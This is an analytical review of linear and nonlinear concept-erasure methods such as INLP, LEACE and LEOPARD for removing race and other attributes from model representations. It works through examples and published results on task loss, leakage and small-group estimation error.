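Suppose a representation has two coordinates, a task label *Y* and a race label *Z*, each equal to −1 for half of people and +1 for the other half. The two labels agree for 80% of people. INLP's first classifier uses the race coordinate, which predicts race perfectly, and INLP deletes it. The task coordinate still predicts race with 80% accuracy, so the second classifier uses that, and INLP deletes it too, leaving no coordinates for the task.

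LEACE deletes one dimension and keeps the combination *Y* − 0.6*Z*, which has the same average in both groups. The R² for the task falls from 1 to 0.64. Yet *Y* − 0.6*Z* is positive whenever *Y* is +1 and negative whenever *Y* is −1, so a classifier is still right every time. (A fall in R² need not lower accuracy at all.)

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the trouble can begin in the first round. They assume conditions that should favour INLP: separate coordinates hold the task features and the features caused by the concept, and the concept features alone can predict the concept label perfectly. The probing classifier, which INLP trains to predict the concept, maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest points.

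Even then, the probing classifier gives some weight to the task features if they also separate the concept's two classes among the points nearest the boundary. Tilting the boundary slightly towards the task features moves it further from those points, which widens the margin but doesn't improve accuracy.

The projection then mixes the two kinds of feature. Suppose the task coordinate is *m*, the race coordinate is *p*, and the probing classifier's direction is (0.6, 0.8) when it should be (0, 1). After the projection, the task coordinate becomes 0.64*m* − 0.48*p*. Before the projection, a task classifier that used only *m* gave the same score to two people with *m* = 1, one with *p* = 2 and the other with *p* = −2. It now gives them −0.32 and 1.6, so race has changed the classifier's decision for one of them. Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections can't undo this mixing, and that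 enough rounds can shrink every vector to zero.

They tested this by running INLP on task classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each classifier only on examples with one value of the concept label, then froze it. A harmless eraser should not change the classifier's accuracy. The datasets varied in how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

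In a dataset of tweets with binary labels for sentiment and the author's race, INLP eventually pushed sentiment accuracy below 60% at every level of agreement between the two labels above 50%. The same happened with tweets labelled for gender, where the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. When the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept to remove was negation words, accuracy fell to chance. On synthetic text, accuracy fell to 50% even when the task label and the concept were uncorrelated, and it fell sooner when the correlation was higher.

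Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic text the concept was sentence length, which the experimenters could change directly to measure its effect on the classifier. With 80% agreement, task accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure.

Some of this damage is specific to INLP, and some follows from the goal of linear guardedness. Kumar and colleagues count an eraser as successful only if it leaves correlated task features intact. Linear guardedness makes that impossible, because a score based on a correlated task feature differs on average between groups. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE also has to mix race into the task score, so among people with *Y* = +1, the surviving score is 0.4 for one group and 1.6 for the other. INLP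 adds to the damage by deleting the remaining dimension.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) call existing removal methods overzealous because they also remove some desirable features (*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*). Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) report that INLP makes random changes to the vectors (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*).

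### Small groups

So far we have assumed that the class means are known exactly. In practice a developer estimates them from data, and a finer taxonomy leaves fewer people in each category.

In whitened coordinates, each coordinate of a group's mean has an error variance of about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the group. Over all *d* coordinates, the expected squared error is about

*d* / *n*

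For a 768-dimensional representation and a group of 50, the squared error is 15.4, so the estimated mean typically lies about 3.9 units from the true one, where one unit is the standard deviation of the whole population in any direction. For a group of 5,000, the squared error is 0.15 and the distance is about 0.4 units.

Suppose the group's true mean lies a distance *D* from everyone else's, and that the developer knows the other means and the covariance matrix precisely. The eraser deletes the direction towards the estimated mean, which is the true difference plus noise. On new people, it removes roughly this share of the squared gap:

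*D*² / (*D*² + *d*/*n*)

| People in the group | Expected squared error | Share of squared gap removed, *D* = 1 | Share of squared gap removed, *D* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.4 | 6% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 87% | 99% |

With 50 people and a difference of one unit, the eraser deletes a direction that is mostly noise and leaves 94% of the squared gap. The erasure still looks perfect on the fitting data, because the group's mean matches the others exactly there. Race can be encoded strongly enough that *D* is much larger than 1, and the eraser then removes more of the gap, but 50 people are still too few.

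Task performance also doesn't show whether an eraser has protected the rare groups. Removing a direction that is mostly noise reduces a refitted regression's explained variance by about 1/768 on average. A developer could therefore fit an eraser to nineteen categories, see hardly any loss on the task and assume that the method had erased all nineteen, even though the rare groups were as exposed as before.

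A developer can test new people for leakage, but has to choose the test carefully. Estimating the full mean from another 50 people in the group gives the same squared error of 15.4, which is large enough to hide a gap of one unit. Along a single direction chosen in advance, the error variance is only 1/50, so a gap of one unit would be easy to see, but the developer has to know which direction to check.

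Merging rare groups reduces the noise. Ten groups of 50 make one category of 500, with a squared error of 1.5, and the eraser then removes about 39% of a squared gap of one. But that gap is between the merged category's average and everyone else's, and the ten groups' separate differences from the majority can partly cancel in that average, so the estimated difference may not be true of any of the groups. Keeping the groups separate targets the right differences, but very small groups have too little data to estimate them. I don't see a way round this for such groups without more data.

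### Using each person's label

Ordinary LEACE deletes whole directions because it has to treat everyone with the same vector alike. The version that uses each person's label, which EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, calls oracle LEACE, removes only the differences between class means. Its formula is

*x*′ = *x* − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (*z* − E[*Z*])

Here Σ_XZ is the cross-covariance matrix *C*, Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the label indicators, and ⁺ again marks a pseudoinverse. The formula subtracts from each vector its least-squares prediction from the person's label, then adds a constant to preserve the overall mean. This leaves a regression residual, which is always uncorrelated with the predictor, so the erased vectors have zero covariance with the label. EleutherAI proves that no other edit achieves zero covariance with a smaller mean squared change.

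With two equally large groups, the formula moves each group halfway towards the other. If race accounts for 20% of the variance along the direction that LEACE would delete, oracle LEACE removes 0.2 units of variance in whitened coordinates, while ordinary LEACE removes the full unit. In the one-dimensional example where the vector equals *Y* + *Z*, ordinary LEACE leaves a constant, but oracle LEACE subtracts *Z* and recovers the task label *Y* exactly.

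The edit can make race easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. Imagine a coordinate that records adults' ages in whole years, with group averages of 40.2 and 43.7 and an overall average of 42.0. Oracle LEACE adds 1.8 to every age in the first group and subtracts 1.7 from every age in the second. Both groups now average 42.0, but every value in the first ends in .8 and every value in the second ends in .3, so a nonlinear classifier can identify the group from the decimal.

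EleutherAI saw this backfire in preliminary experiments, where deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It therefore advises against training deep networks on vectors from oracle LEACE and suggests using the method with frozen models, which can't adapt to such traces. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about race, because it applies the same function to everyone without using their label.

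Oracle LEACE is also less reliable for small groups. It shifts each new person's representation by the estimated group difference, so after erasure the group's true mean is off by the full estimation error. For the group of 50 with a true gap of one unit, erasure replaces that gap with a new one of about 3.9 units.

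## Experiments that vary the number of categories or dimensions removed

Erasing more categories can lower task performance because the representation loses dimensions or because the task relied on the directions removed. Researchers can separate these two effects by varying the number of categories while keeping the vectors and task the same, and by comparing the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions. Most experiments that do this erase information about grammar, gender or the source of a document. The main one that includes race adds categories by combining race with other attributes.

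### Eighty groups of tweet authors

Subramanian and colleagues used English tweets from *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*. Each tweet is labelled as hate speech or not and has four binary labels for its author: race (white or other), gender, age (above the median or not) and location (in the US or not). After dropping tweets with a missing label, they had about 23,000 for training and 5,000 each for development and testing.

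To catch bias against combinations of attributes, Subramanian and colleagues listed every group they could define with one or more of four binary attributes. Each attribute either takes one of its two values or is left unspecified, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Excluding the combination with no attributes specified leaves 80 overlapping groups, such as "women", "white women" and "white women in the US".

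They first extended INLP to this list by using a yes-or-no classifier for each group. By their count, each round then removes 80 dimensions. Performance on the hate-speech task dropped sharply after four rounds, which had removed up to 320 dimensions.

LEACE would need to remove at most 15 dimensions for the same 80 groups. Each group consists of one or more of the 16 full combinations of the four attributes, so making the means of those 16 combinations equal also makes the means of all 80 groups equal. By the crossing rule, this removes at most 16 − 1 dimensions. If the effects of the four attributes are additive, removing 4 dimensions is enough.

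INLP deletes so many more dimensions because its logistic regression weights for a group aren't a weighted sum of the weights for its subgroups, such as "white women" and "other women" within "women". With least-squares classifiers they would be, and all 80 directions would fit into 15 dimensions even in the first round.

Subramanian and colleagues repaired INLP differently. They still train a full set of new classifiers in each round, but they stack the weight vectors and delete only their principal component, the direction that the classifiers share most. On the development set, this gave a much better trade-off between performance and fairness than deleting all 80 directions at once.

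The performance measure is F1, which combines the share of hateful tweets that the classifier catches with the share of flagged tweets that are hateful. The fairness measure, called a violation, is the distance between the share of hateful tweets caught in each group and the overall share. The table gives test-set results for the fairest version that lost no more than 5% or 10% of performance on the development set.

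| Groups used to fit INLP | Allowed loss | F1 | Average violation | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | – | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| 8 single-attribute groups | 5% | 0.763 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| 16 full combinations | 5% | 0.785 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| 80 overlapping groups | 5% | 0.778 | 0.086 | 0.453 |
| 8 single-attribute groups | 10% | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| 16 full combinations | 10% | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
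| 80 overlapping groups | 10% | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 |

With a 5% allowance, the longest list brought no benefit, and the worst-treated group ended up further from the average than before any erasure. With a 10% allowance, the longest list nearly halved the average violation at about the same F1 as the shorter lists. These differences are probably noisy, because a full combination has on average only about 300 of the 5,000 test tweets, and only the hateful ones count towards a violation.

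A competing method trained the whole classifier with a limit on each group's violation. With a 5% allowance and all 80 groups, it had an F1 of 0.759, an average violation of 0.059 and a largest violation of 0.135. INLP's violations were much larger at a similar F1, but a developer who can't retrain the model can't use the competing method.

The second test used short web biographies of nurses and surgeons, with two attributes: gender, and whether the person's country is wealthy. These attributes give eight overlapping groups, for which LEACE would need at most 3 dimensions. The original classifier had an F1 of 0.955 and an average violation of 0.100. With a 5% allowance, INLP fitted to the single attributes had an F1 of 0.949 and an average violation of 0.087, while INLP fitted to all eight groups had 0.917 and 0.090. Fitting to all eight groups instead of the single attributes therefore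 lowered F1 by about three points and improved only the largest violation, from 0.291 to 0.242. In this dataset, 90% of surgeons are men and 87% of nurses are women, so gender directions overlap heavily with the task.

Race had only two values in the first test and was absent from the second. The results therefore concern race combined with other attributes, and how much INLP removes unnecessarily as the number of categories grows. Splitting "other" into Black, Asian and Hispanic authors might reduce task performance more or less than crossing race with age and location, because INLP would remove different directions.

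### Separating the cost of rank from the cost of the concept

Part-of-speech tags, like race categories, come in coarse and fine lists. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammar to predict words. They used INLP to erase grammatical labels from the vectors just before the model's word-prediction layer and measured how far its accuracy fell. They did this for a list of 12 coarse tags, such as "noun" and "verb", and for a list of 45 fine ones.

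INLP removed 264 directions for the coarse tags and 585 for the fine tags. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9% with the coarse tags and to 12.3% with the fine tags. The larger drop could be because fine tags matter more for predicting words or because INLP removed 321 more directions.

To separate the explanations, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions. These are related to the tags only by chance, so any accuracy lost by deleting them comes from having fewer dimensions. Any further loss from erasing the tags comes from which directions the eraser chose. Accuracy fell to 89.7% after deleting 264 random directions, the number INLP removed for 12 tags, and to 56.5% after deleting 585, the number it removed for 45 tags. Going from 12 to 45 tags therefore lowered accuracy by about 50 points with INLP and 33 points with random directions. By this comparison,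 about two thirds of the extra loss came from the number of dimensions removed.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the test with both INLP and LEACE. They also erased a third list of labels, the 41 dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. Each random control in the table deletes as many directions as the eraser it is compared with. Accuracy before erasure was 94.1%.

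| Erased label | Categories | Rank removed, LEACE | Accuracy, LEACE | Accuracy, random control | Rank removed, INLP | Accuracy, INLP | Accuracy, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 12 | 9 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 198 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Dependencies | 41 | 31 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 629 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Fine tags | 45 | 34 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 617 | 14.6% | 4.9% |

With LEACE, going from 12 to 45 tags raised the loss from 3.9 to 23.2 points, while the random controls never lost more than half a point. Nearly all the extra loss came from erasing the information in the fine tags. The results for dependency labels support this, since erasing them removed almost as many dimensions as erasing the fine tags but led to a loss of only 7.3 points.

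The pattern was similar when BERT predicted hidden words, which it did with 57.0% accuracy before erasure. Erasing the coarse tags with LEACE lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 8.8 for the dependencies and 19.4 for the fine tags. The paper reports single runs, so small differences in either test mean little, but the gap between coarse and fine tags is far too large to be due to chance in one run.

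INLP is much less informative. To erase the fine tags, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed 765 directions, while Elazar and colleagues had needed 585. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in training the classifiers. Many of the 765 directions overlap, so the rank fell by only 617. With 765 directions, the random control did more damage than erasing the tags, and the effect of the tags disappeared. The two studies erased the same categories from the same model by the same method, but their results supported opposite conclusions because the number of rounds differed.

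The random control removes as many directions as the eraser but moves the vectors less, because directions that encode grammar can hold more variance than random ones. In the hidden-word test, the vectors had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.97 after random erasure of 45 directions and 0.86 after LEACE erased the fine tags, where 1 means that the direction is unchanged. Some of the damage attributed to erasing the tags may therefore come from making a larger edit to a frozen model.

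As a second control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct tags back as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. After LEACE, accuracy reached 96.8% for both the coarse and the fine tags. After INLP, it reached 96.6% for the coarse tags but only 92.2% for the fine ones, so INLP had destroyed information that the tags couldn't replace. The test is lenient on LEACE because a correct tag is a strong clue to the word, but it suggests that using LEACE to remove the fine tags did little damage beyond hiding them.

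The loss of accuracy also varied widely by word class, which the average didn't show. Erasing the coarse tags with LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" by 68 points but left accuracy on verbs unchanged. Erasing race could likewise leave average diagnostic accuracy almost unchanged while greatly reducing accuracy on one of fourteen diagnoses, so developers should check each diagnosis separately.

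The accuracy lost by erasing grammatical information can't be used to predict the loss from erasing race. The random controls are more useful because they don't depend on what the label means. Deleting 45 random directions out of 768 barely reduced BERT's accuracy, and erasing even nineteen race categories removes only 18 directions. If erasing that many categories greatly reduced accuracy, overlap between race and the task would be a likelier cause than the number of dimensions lost.

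### One layer or all of them

*LEACE* erased information about 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time, and the later layers then processed the edited vectors. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, did the most damage at layer 6. For its own 17-dimension edit, *LEACE* reports only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest drop in accuracy at layer 11.

Linear classifiers recover part of speech best from layers earlier than those where erasing it does the most harm. Erasing a label can therefore do little harm even in a layer that encodes it clearly. The same may be true of race in X-ray vectors, so high accuracy at predicting race from them doesn't by itself mean that erasing race will greatly reduce task performance.

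Erasing the tags from every layer takes more care, because editing one layer changes the vectors in all later ones. Concept scrubbing fits an eraser to the first layer, applies it, computes the next layer from the edited vectors, and repeats these steps for each later layer. According to *LEACE*, doing this with INLP would reduce the model's output to gibberish.

Erasing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions did almost no harm to the largest model in each of two families, as was the case with LLaMA 7B. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

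| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

All three edits have the same rank, yet on LLaMA 30B the loss ranges from 0.62 to 3.16, so the number of dimensions evidently explains almost none of this damage. In the LLaMA family, the loss after LEACE rose with model size, from 1.73 for 7B to 1.84 for 13B and 1.96 for 30B, even though 17 dimensions are a smaller share of a larger model's longer vectors. On Pythia 12B, even LEACE left the model worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

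These models are frozen, and the edits accumulate over dozens of layers. A developer who erases race once, from the output of an image encoder, and then refits a diagnostic classifier faces a much smaller risk of losing performance.

### Gains that come from losing dimensions

Deleting dimensions can also raise a score, and it is easy to credit the erasure method for the increase. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared INLP with mean projection, which deletes the direction from one class mean to the other. Mean projection removes as many dimensions as LEACE, but without whitening.

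On 300-dimensional word vectors for words labelled male or female, one mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, close to chance. INLP took 14 rounds to do the same. When neutral words were added as a third class, mean projection lowered accuracy to 34.2% by removing two directions, while INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, while 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

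INLP looked better than mean projection on two other measures, however. The first was SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and these ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, but only to 0.385 after one mean projection. Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that gender was distorting the similarities. If so, the extra rounds might be removing subtler traces of gender that one projection misses.

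Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of the rise came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when a linear classifier could already hardly detect gender. They therefore replaced the extra rounds with random directions, favouring those in which the data vary most, and repeated this 500 times. One mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave an average correlation of 0.478, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.50 that includes INLP's result. Thirty-five random directions with no gender projection gave 0.447, nearly two thirds of the gain.

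The second measure was WEAT, which tests whether stereotyped words lie closer to men's or women's names. The ideal score is zero. On one version of the test, the score was 0.173 after mean projection and 0.008 after INLP. Adding random projections to mean projection again brought the average down to INLP's level. Random projections alone didn't help and mostly made the scores slightly worse, so removing the gender direction was necessary, but the further improvement was unrelated to gender.

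If erasing nineteen race categories gives a better bias score than erasing two, the finer taxonomy may have captured real differences between groups that the erasure then removed, or the score may have improved only because the erasure removed 17 more dimensions. Telling these explanations apart requires a random control of the same rank.

### Erasing the source or language of a document

In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase the source or language from vectors that represent whole documents. Erasure improved performance at finding or grouping documents on the same subject. Without it, documents in a collection that mixes sources tend to cluster by source instead.

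The lists of categories in the main tests mostly had two or three values, so LEACE removed only one or two dimensions. One collection combined congressional bills, newspaper articles and executive orders. Fan and colleagues didn't erase its labels for 21 policy topics, which were the target of the clustering. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. For MiniLM, a small embedding model, erasing information about the source raised purity from 0.269 to 0.411.

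Erasing language made a bigger difference. On summaries of Swiss court cases, the multilingual model E5-base ranked a summary's French or German counterpart first 17.8% of the time before LEACE erased language from its representations, and 74.8% of the time afterward.

One dimension can matter this much because these tasks use distances between vectors without rescaling them. In the Swiss vectors, the direction with the most variance separated French from German almost perfectly, so distance largely reflected language. Across the collections of paired documents, LEACE helped more when the direction with the most variance accounted for a larger share of the total variance (correlation 0.79). If race dominated the distances between X-ray vectors in the same way, erasing it could improve a search for patients with the same disease.

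Fan and colleagues also tested whether erasure harmed performance on unrelated tasks. They took erasers fitted to two pairs of sources and applied them to retrieval benchmarks for legal and news texts. They measured performance with NDCG@10, which rates the top ten results on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across two models and eight tasks, no score fell by more than 0.009, and one rose from 0.197 to 0.218. Deleting the direction with the most variance, which also removes a single dimension, drastically lowered the scores on the legal benchmarks.

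Erasing the source label did not, however, improve retrieval for pairs of English news articles, where the label had dozens of values, many with only a handful of articles. This result fits the theory that an eraser fitted to a small group of examples mostly deletes noise. Fan and colleagues suggest first merging similar sources, for example into local and national newspapers. But this is only one dataset, and source may have mattered less there.

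### The missing experiment on race

No published study appears to have erased race at several levels of detail from the same representations. Work on the hate-speech tweets has kept race binary and added other attributes. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) measures how well classifiers perform for the worst-off group as the number of binary attributes grows. The race label that Saillenfest and Lemberger erased was also binary. The comparison of 12 and 45 part-of-speech tags remains the closest substitute for such a study.

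The missing experiment would start with people who reported their own race in detail, for instance in nineteen categories. Researchers would merge these into five categories, and then merge those five into two. They would fit LEACE to the same vectors once for each set of categories, removing up to 18, 4 and 1 dimensions, and measure performance on several tasks each time, with the task classifier both frozen and refitted.

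Erasing random subspaces of equal rank would show how much task performance is lost by removing dimensions alone, as it did for grammar. A second control could shuffle the detailed labels among people who share a coarse label. This would preserve the number and sizes of the categories but make their true means equal within each coarse category. Seventeen of the shuffled list's 18 directions would then reflect only sampling noise. If erasing the real 19 categories reduced performance no more than erasing the shuffled ones, the additional loss from using detailed categories would come from their number rather than the finer racial differences.

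To measure leakage, researchers would train new classifiers on the output of each of the three erasers to predict the categories in all three lists. They would test these classifiers on people whom the eraser had not seen and report a separate result for every group. This would show how much detail a coarse eraser leaves behind, and whether a fine eraser protects the rare groups in new data or only in the data used to fit it. A second dataset with a different mix of groups would test whether the coarse eraser stops working when the proportions change.

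The main obstacle is probably sample size. With 768-dimensional vectors, researchers would need 7,680 people per group to reduce the squared error of each estimated group mean to 0.1, or about 146,000 people for nineteen groups. If the smallest group were 0.1% of the population and they sampled at random, they would need 7.7 million. They could instead recruit more people from the rare groups or compress the vectors first. With 64 dimensions, 640 people per group would give the same precision, but removing 18 dimensions would then take away 28% of the representation, and the effect would no longer be small.

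## Experiments that erase race from text representations

The experiments that have erased race from text representations use only two or three groups. With so few groups, LEACE would remove one or two dimensions, but the methods in these experiments remove from none to 285 of 300.

### Three groups of words

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for gender to attributes with more than two values. They trained word vectors on about 56 million sentences by US users of Reddit. For race, they chose three groups (Caucasians, African Americans and Asian Americans) and collected words for each from social-science studies, many of them about stereotypes. The original vectors produced analogies such as "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen".

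This method treats race as a property of words rather than of people. It starts with "defining sets", each with a word for every group. It subtracts each set's average vector from the vectors of the words in that set, pools the differences from all the sets and runs principal component analysis on them. The first few components form the "bias subspace".

Hard debiasing then removes the subspace from the vectors of words that should be racially neutral, and gives the words in each defining set components of equal length within the subspace. Every neutral word is then equally far from all the words in a set. The aim is to stop a word like "laborer" from being closer to one group's words than to another's, not to hide race, and the group words stay distinct. Soft debiasing only shrinks the neutral words' components in the subspace, and tries to preserve the similarities between words.

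The number of groups doesn't determine the number of components. A defining set of three words contributes at most two directions, because its three differences add up to zero, but *n* sets can span 2*n* directions. Manzini and colleagues let the user choose the number of components, either by looking at how much variance each one explains or by setting a threshold. LEACE's limit of two dimensions for three groups comes from the class means, whereas principal component analysis ignores which group a word belongs to and ranks directions only by variance.

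The two approaches can delete different directions. Suppose there are two groups and two defining sets, each with one word per group. Relative to the set's average, the words for the first and second groups lie at (1, 3) and (−1, −3) in the first set, and at (1, −3) and (−1, 3) in the second. The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so an eraser based on means deletes the first coordinate. The first principal component is the second coordinate, because the words differ three times as much along it. Deleting only that component leaves the group means as far apart as before.

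The second step of hard debiasing also needs at least two components to keep three groups distinct. A line has only two points at any given distance from its centre, so with a single component, two of the three race words in a set would end up with the same vector.

To measure bias, Manzini and colleagues averaged the cosine distance between group words and stereotype words. A distance of 1 means the two word vectors are at right angles, with no association. They also tested the vectors on three standard language tasks: tagging parts of speech, finding names and splitting sentences into phrases. The table gives the change in F1 for part-of-speech tagging after hard debiasing, in points out of 100.

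| Attribute | Groups | Distance before | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing | Tagging, old model | Tagging, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 | −0.98 | −1.37 |
| Race | 3 | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 | −1.17 | −1.65 |
| Religion | 3 | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 | −3.45 | −3.44 |

Race started closest to 1, but the vectors could still be racially biased. The measure averages over all the groups, so "criminal" could be close to one racial group and far from another without affecting the score.

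Debiasing religion lowered tagging performance two to three times as much as debiasing race. Both have three groups, so the number of groups can't explain the difference. For race, performance on the other two tasks improved by about half a point. The small changes are weak evidence, because Manzini and colleagues doubt that many of these changes are statistically significant, and some of the gains they list for religion would push F1 above its maximum of 100.

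Words with similar biases still clustered together after debiasing. Removing more components weakened this pattern, but without a control that removes the same number of random directions, we can't tell whether the extra components contained racial bias.

### Three attributes and a single direction

Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020), in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, debiased word vectors for gender, race and religion at the same time. Race had two groups, represented by typically Black and typically white names, and religion had three (Islam, Christianity and atheism). For each label, LEACE would remove at most one dimension fewer than the number of groups, for a total of up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 dimensions.

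The first method, HardWEAT, deletes one direction from the vectors of neutral words. It finds the first principal component for each of the three attributes and averages them, giving more weight to the more biased attributes. It then makes every neutral word's vector perpendicular to that average. Finally, it spaces the group words evenly around circles so that no group is closer than another to any set of stereotype words.

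HardWEAT reduced bias, as measured by the WEAT test of stereotyped associations, to zero for every attribute in all three collections of vectors that Popović and colleagues tested. HardWEAT chooses positions for the group words that bring the WEAT score to zero, so this result shows that the method worked as designed but is little evidence about biases that WEAT doesn't cover. The new positions also scramble the group words' relations to one another.

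SoftWEAT preserves more of these relations and deletes no dimensions. It shifts the group words and their closest neighbours towards a vector at right angles to the stereotype words. A setting from 0 to 1 determines how far they move. The table compares both methods with conceptor debiasing on GloVe vectors. Conceptor debiasing is an earlier method that shrinks the directions in which the group words vary most. The last two columns show how well the vectors' similarities match human ratings on two sets of word pairs. The unedited vectors scored 76.0 and 40.9.

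| Method | Race bias (WEAT effect size) | RG65 similarity | SimLex similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardWEAT | 0.00 | 63.4 | 40.4 |
| SoftWEAT, 0.4 | 0.51 | 75.4 | 42.0 |
| SoftWEAT, 0.6 | 0.39 | 74.3 | 42.1 |
| SoftWEAT, 1.0 | 0.19 | 71.4 | 42.2 |
| Conceptor debiasing | 0.43 | 68.7 | 47.4 |

Reducing bias lowered similarity scores on RG65, where HardWEAT lost almost 13 points. Scores on SimLex barely fell, so the measured loss depends heavily on the test. Moving words further didn't always reduce bias. With FastText vectors, raising the setting from 0.4 to 1 increased the race score from 0.16 to 0.31. Popović and colleagues explain that words moving away from one stereotype can end up closer to another.

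### Race as dialect: the DIAL tweets

Most of the evidence on erasing race from whole texts comes from DIAL, a dataset of tweets. Its "race" label is either African-American English or Standard American English. The tweets come from the collection that *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* used, in which a statistical model inferred groups from census figures and the users' language. The sentiment label, happy or sad, is based on emojis.

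*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes the race labels as proxies based on dialect, not as self-reported attributes. The label and the vector both depend on the tweet's wording, so an eraser fitted to DIAL learns to remove dialect. If a Black author and a white author both write in Standard American English, they get the same label, and the eraser isn't trained to remove whatever else distinguishes them. Even a leakage of 50% on DIAL wouldn't show that a model can't infer an author's race from names, places or topics.

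Using dialect as a proxy for race also makes the loss in task performance harder to interpret. Some dialect words express emotion, so an eraser that removes dialect may also remove information about sentiment that is unrelated to who wrote the tweet.

### INLP and the mix of labels

Ravfogel and colleagues used these tweets to test how well INLP works when race and sentiment are correlated. They used equal numbers of tweets from each dialect and equal numbers with each sentiment. They varied only the share of happy tweets that were in African-American English, and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix. They applied INLP to the hidden layer of a sentiment classifier and then retrained its final layer. The gap in the table is the difference between dialects in how often the classifier classifies a tweet's sentiment correctly.

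| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76%, 75% | 0.19, 0.16 |
| 60% | 78%, 74% | 0.29, 0.22 |
| 70% | 81%, 66% | 0.38, 0.24 |
| 80% | 84%, 67% | 0.45, 0.15 |

The label has two values in every row, but the loss in accuracy ranges from 1 to 17 points. Before erasure, accuracy rose with the imbalance, probably because the classifier learned to use dialect to predict sentiment. At 80%, guessing sentiment from dialect alone would be right four times out of five. Losing that information explains part of the drop, but accuracy fell well below the 75% measured after INLP on balanced data. INLP probably removed sentiment features too, because they had become useful for predicting dialect.

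At the 80% mix, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the first 180 rounds, which deleted 180 dimensions, greatly narrowed the gap but barely reduced accuracy, and that both fell faster afterwards. In this experiment, they trained each round's classifier on tweets of a single sentiment, to hide dialect among happy and sad tweets separately. An eraser based on class means could do this by removing at most two dimensions, one for each sentiment.

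### From 299 dimensions to 15

Saillenfest and Lemberger developed the nonlinear eraser LEOPARD to hide more than LEACE can. It learns a projection that makes the groups' entire distributions match, not just their means. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A cascaded version applies LEACE first and then projects what remains.

The comparison included two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM. Both train a neural network to spread out the vectors of each group until the groups overlap. All the methods edited the same 300-dimensional vectors, from an encoder that other researchers had already tuned for sentiment. The data were balanced, so chance is 50% for both labels. The last column is the difference between dialects in the share of tweets the classifier labels happy, plus the difference in the share it labels sad.

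| Method | Dimensions left | Accuracy on dialect | Accuracy on sentiment | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 300 | 88.0% | 75.8% | 0.26 |
| LEACE | 299 | 84.5% | 75.7% | 0.17 |
| LEOPARD | 200 | 84.8% | 75.2% | 0.18 |
| LEOPARD | 100 | 78.9% | 74.4% | 0.18 |
| LEOPARD | 50 | 70.2% | 71.6% | 0.13 |
| LEOPARD | 15 | 56.8% | 67.4% | 0.02 |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 50 | 67.6% | 71.8% | 0.08 |
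| LEOPARD, cascaded | 15 | 57.2% | 70.2% | 0.07 |
| FaRM | 264 | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.06 |
| KRaM | 168 | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.04 |

LEOPARD had to delete about 100 dimensions to reduce leakage as much as LEACE did by deleting one. LEOPARD's first 200 deletions lowered accuracy by 9 points on dialect but only 1.4 on sentiment. The next 85 lowered it by 22 points on dialect and 7 on sentiment. Most of the 300 dimensions evidently held little information about sentiment that the others lacked, which is plausible for an encoder tuned to sentiment.

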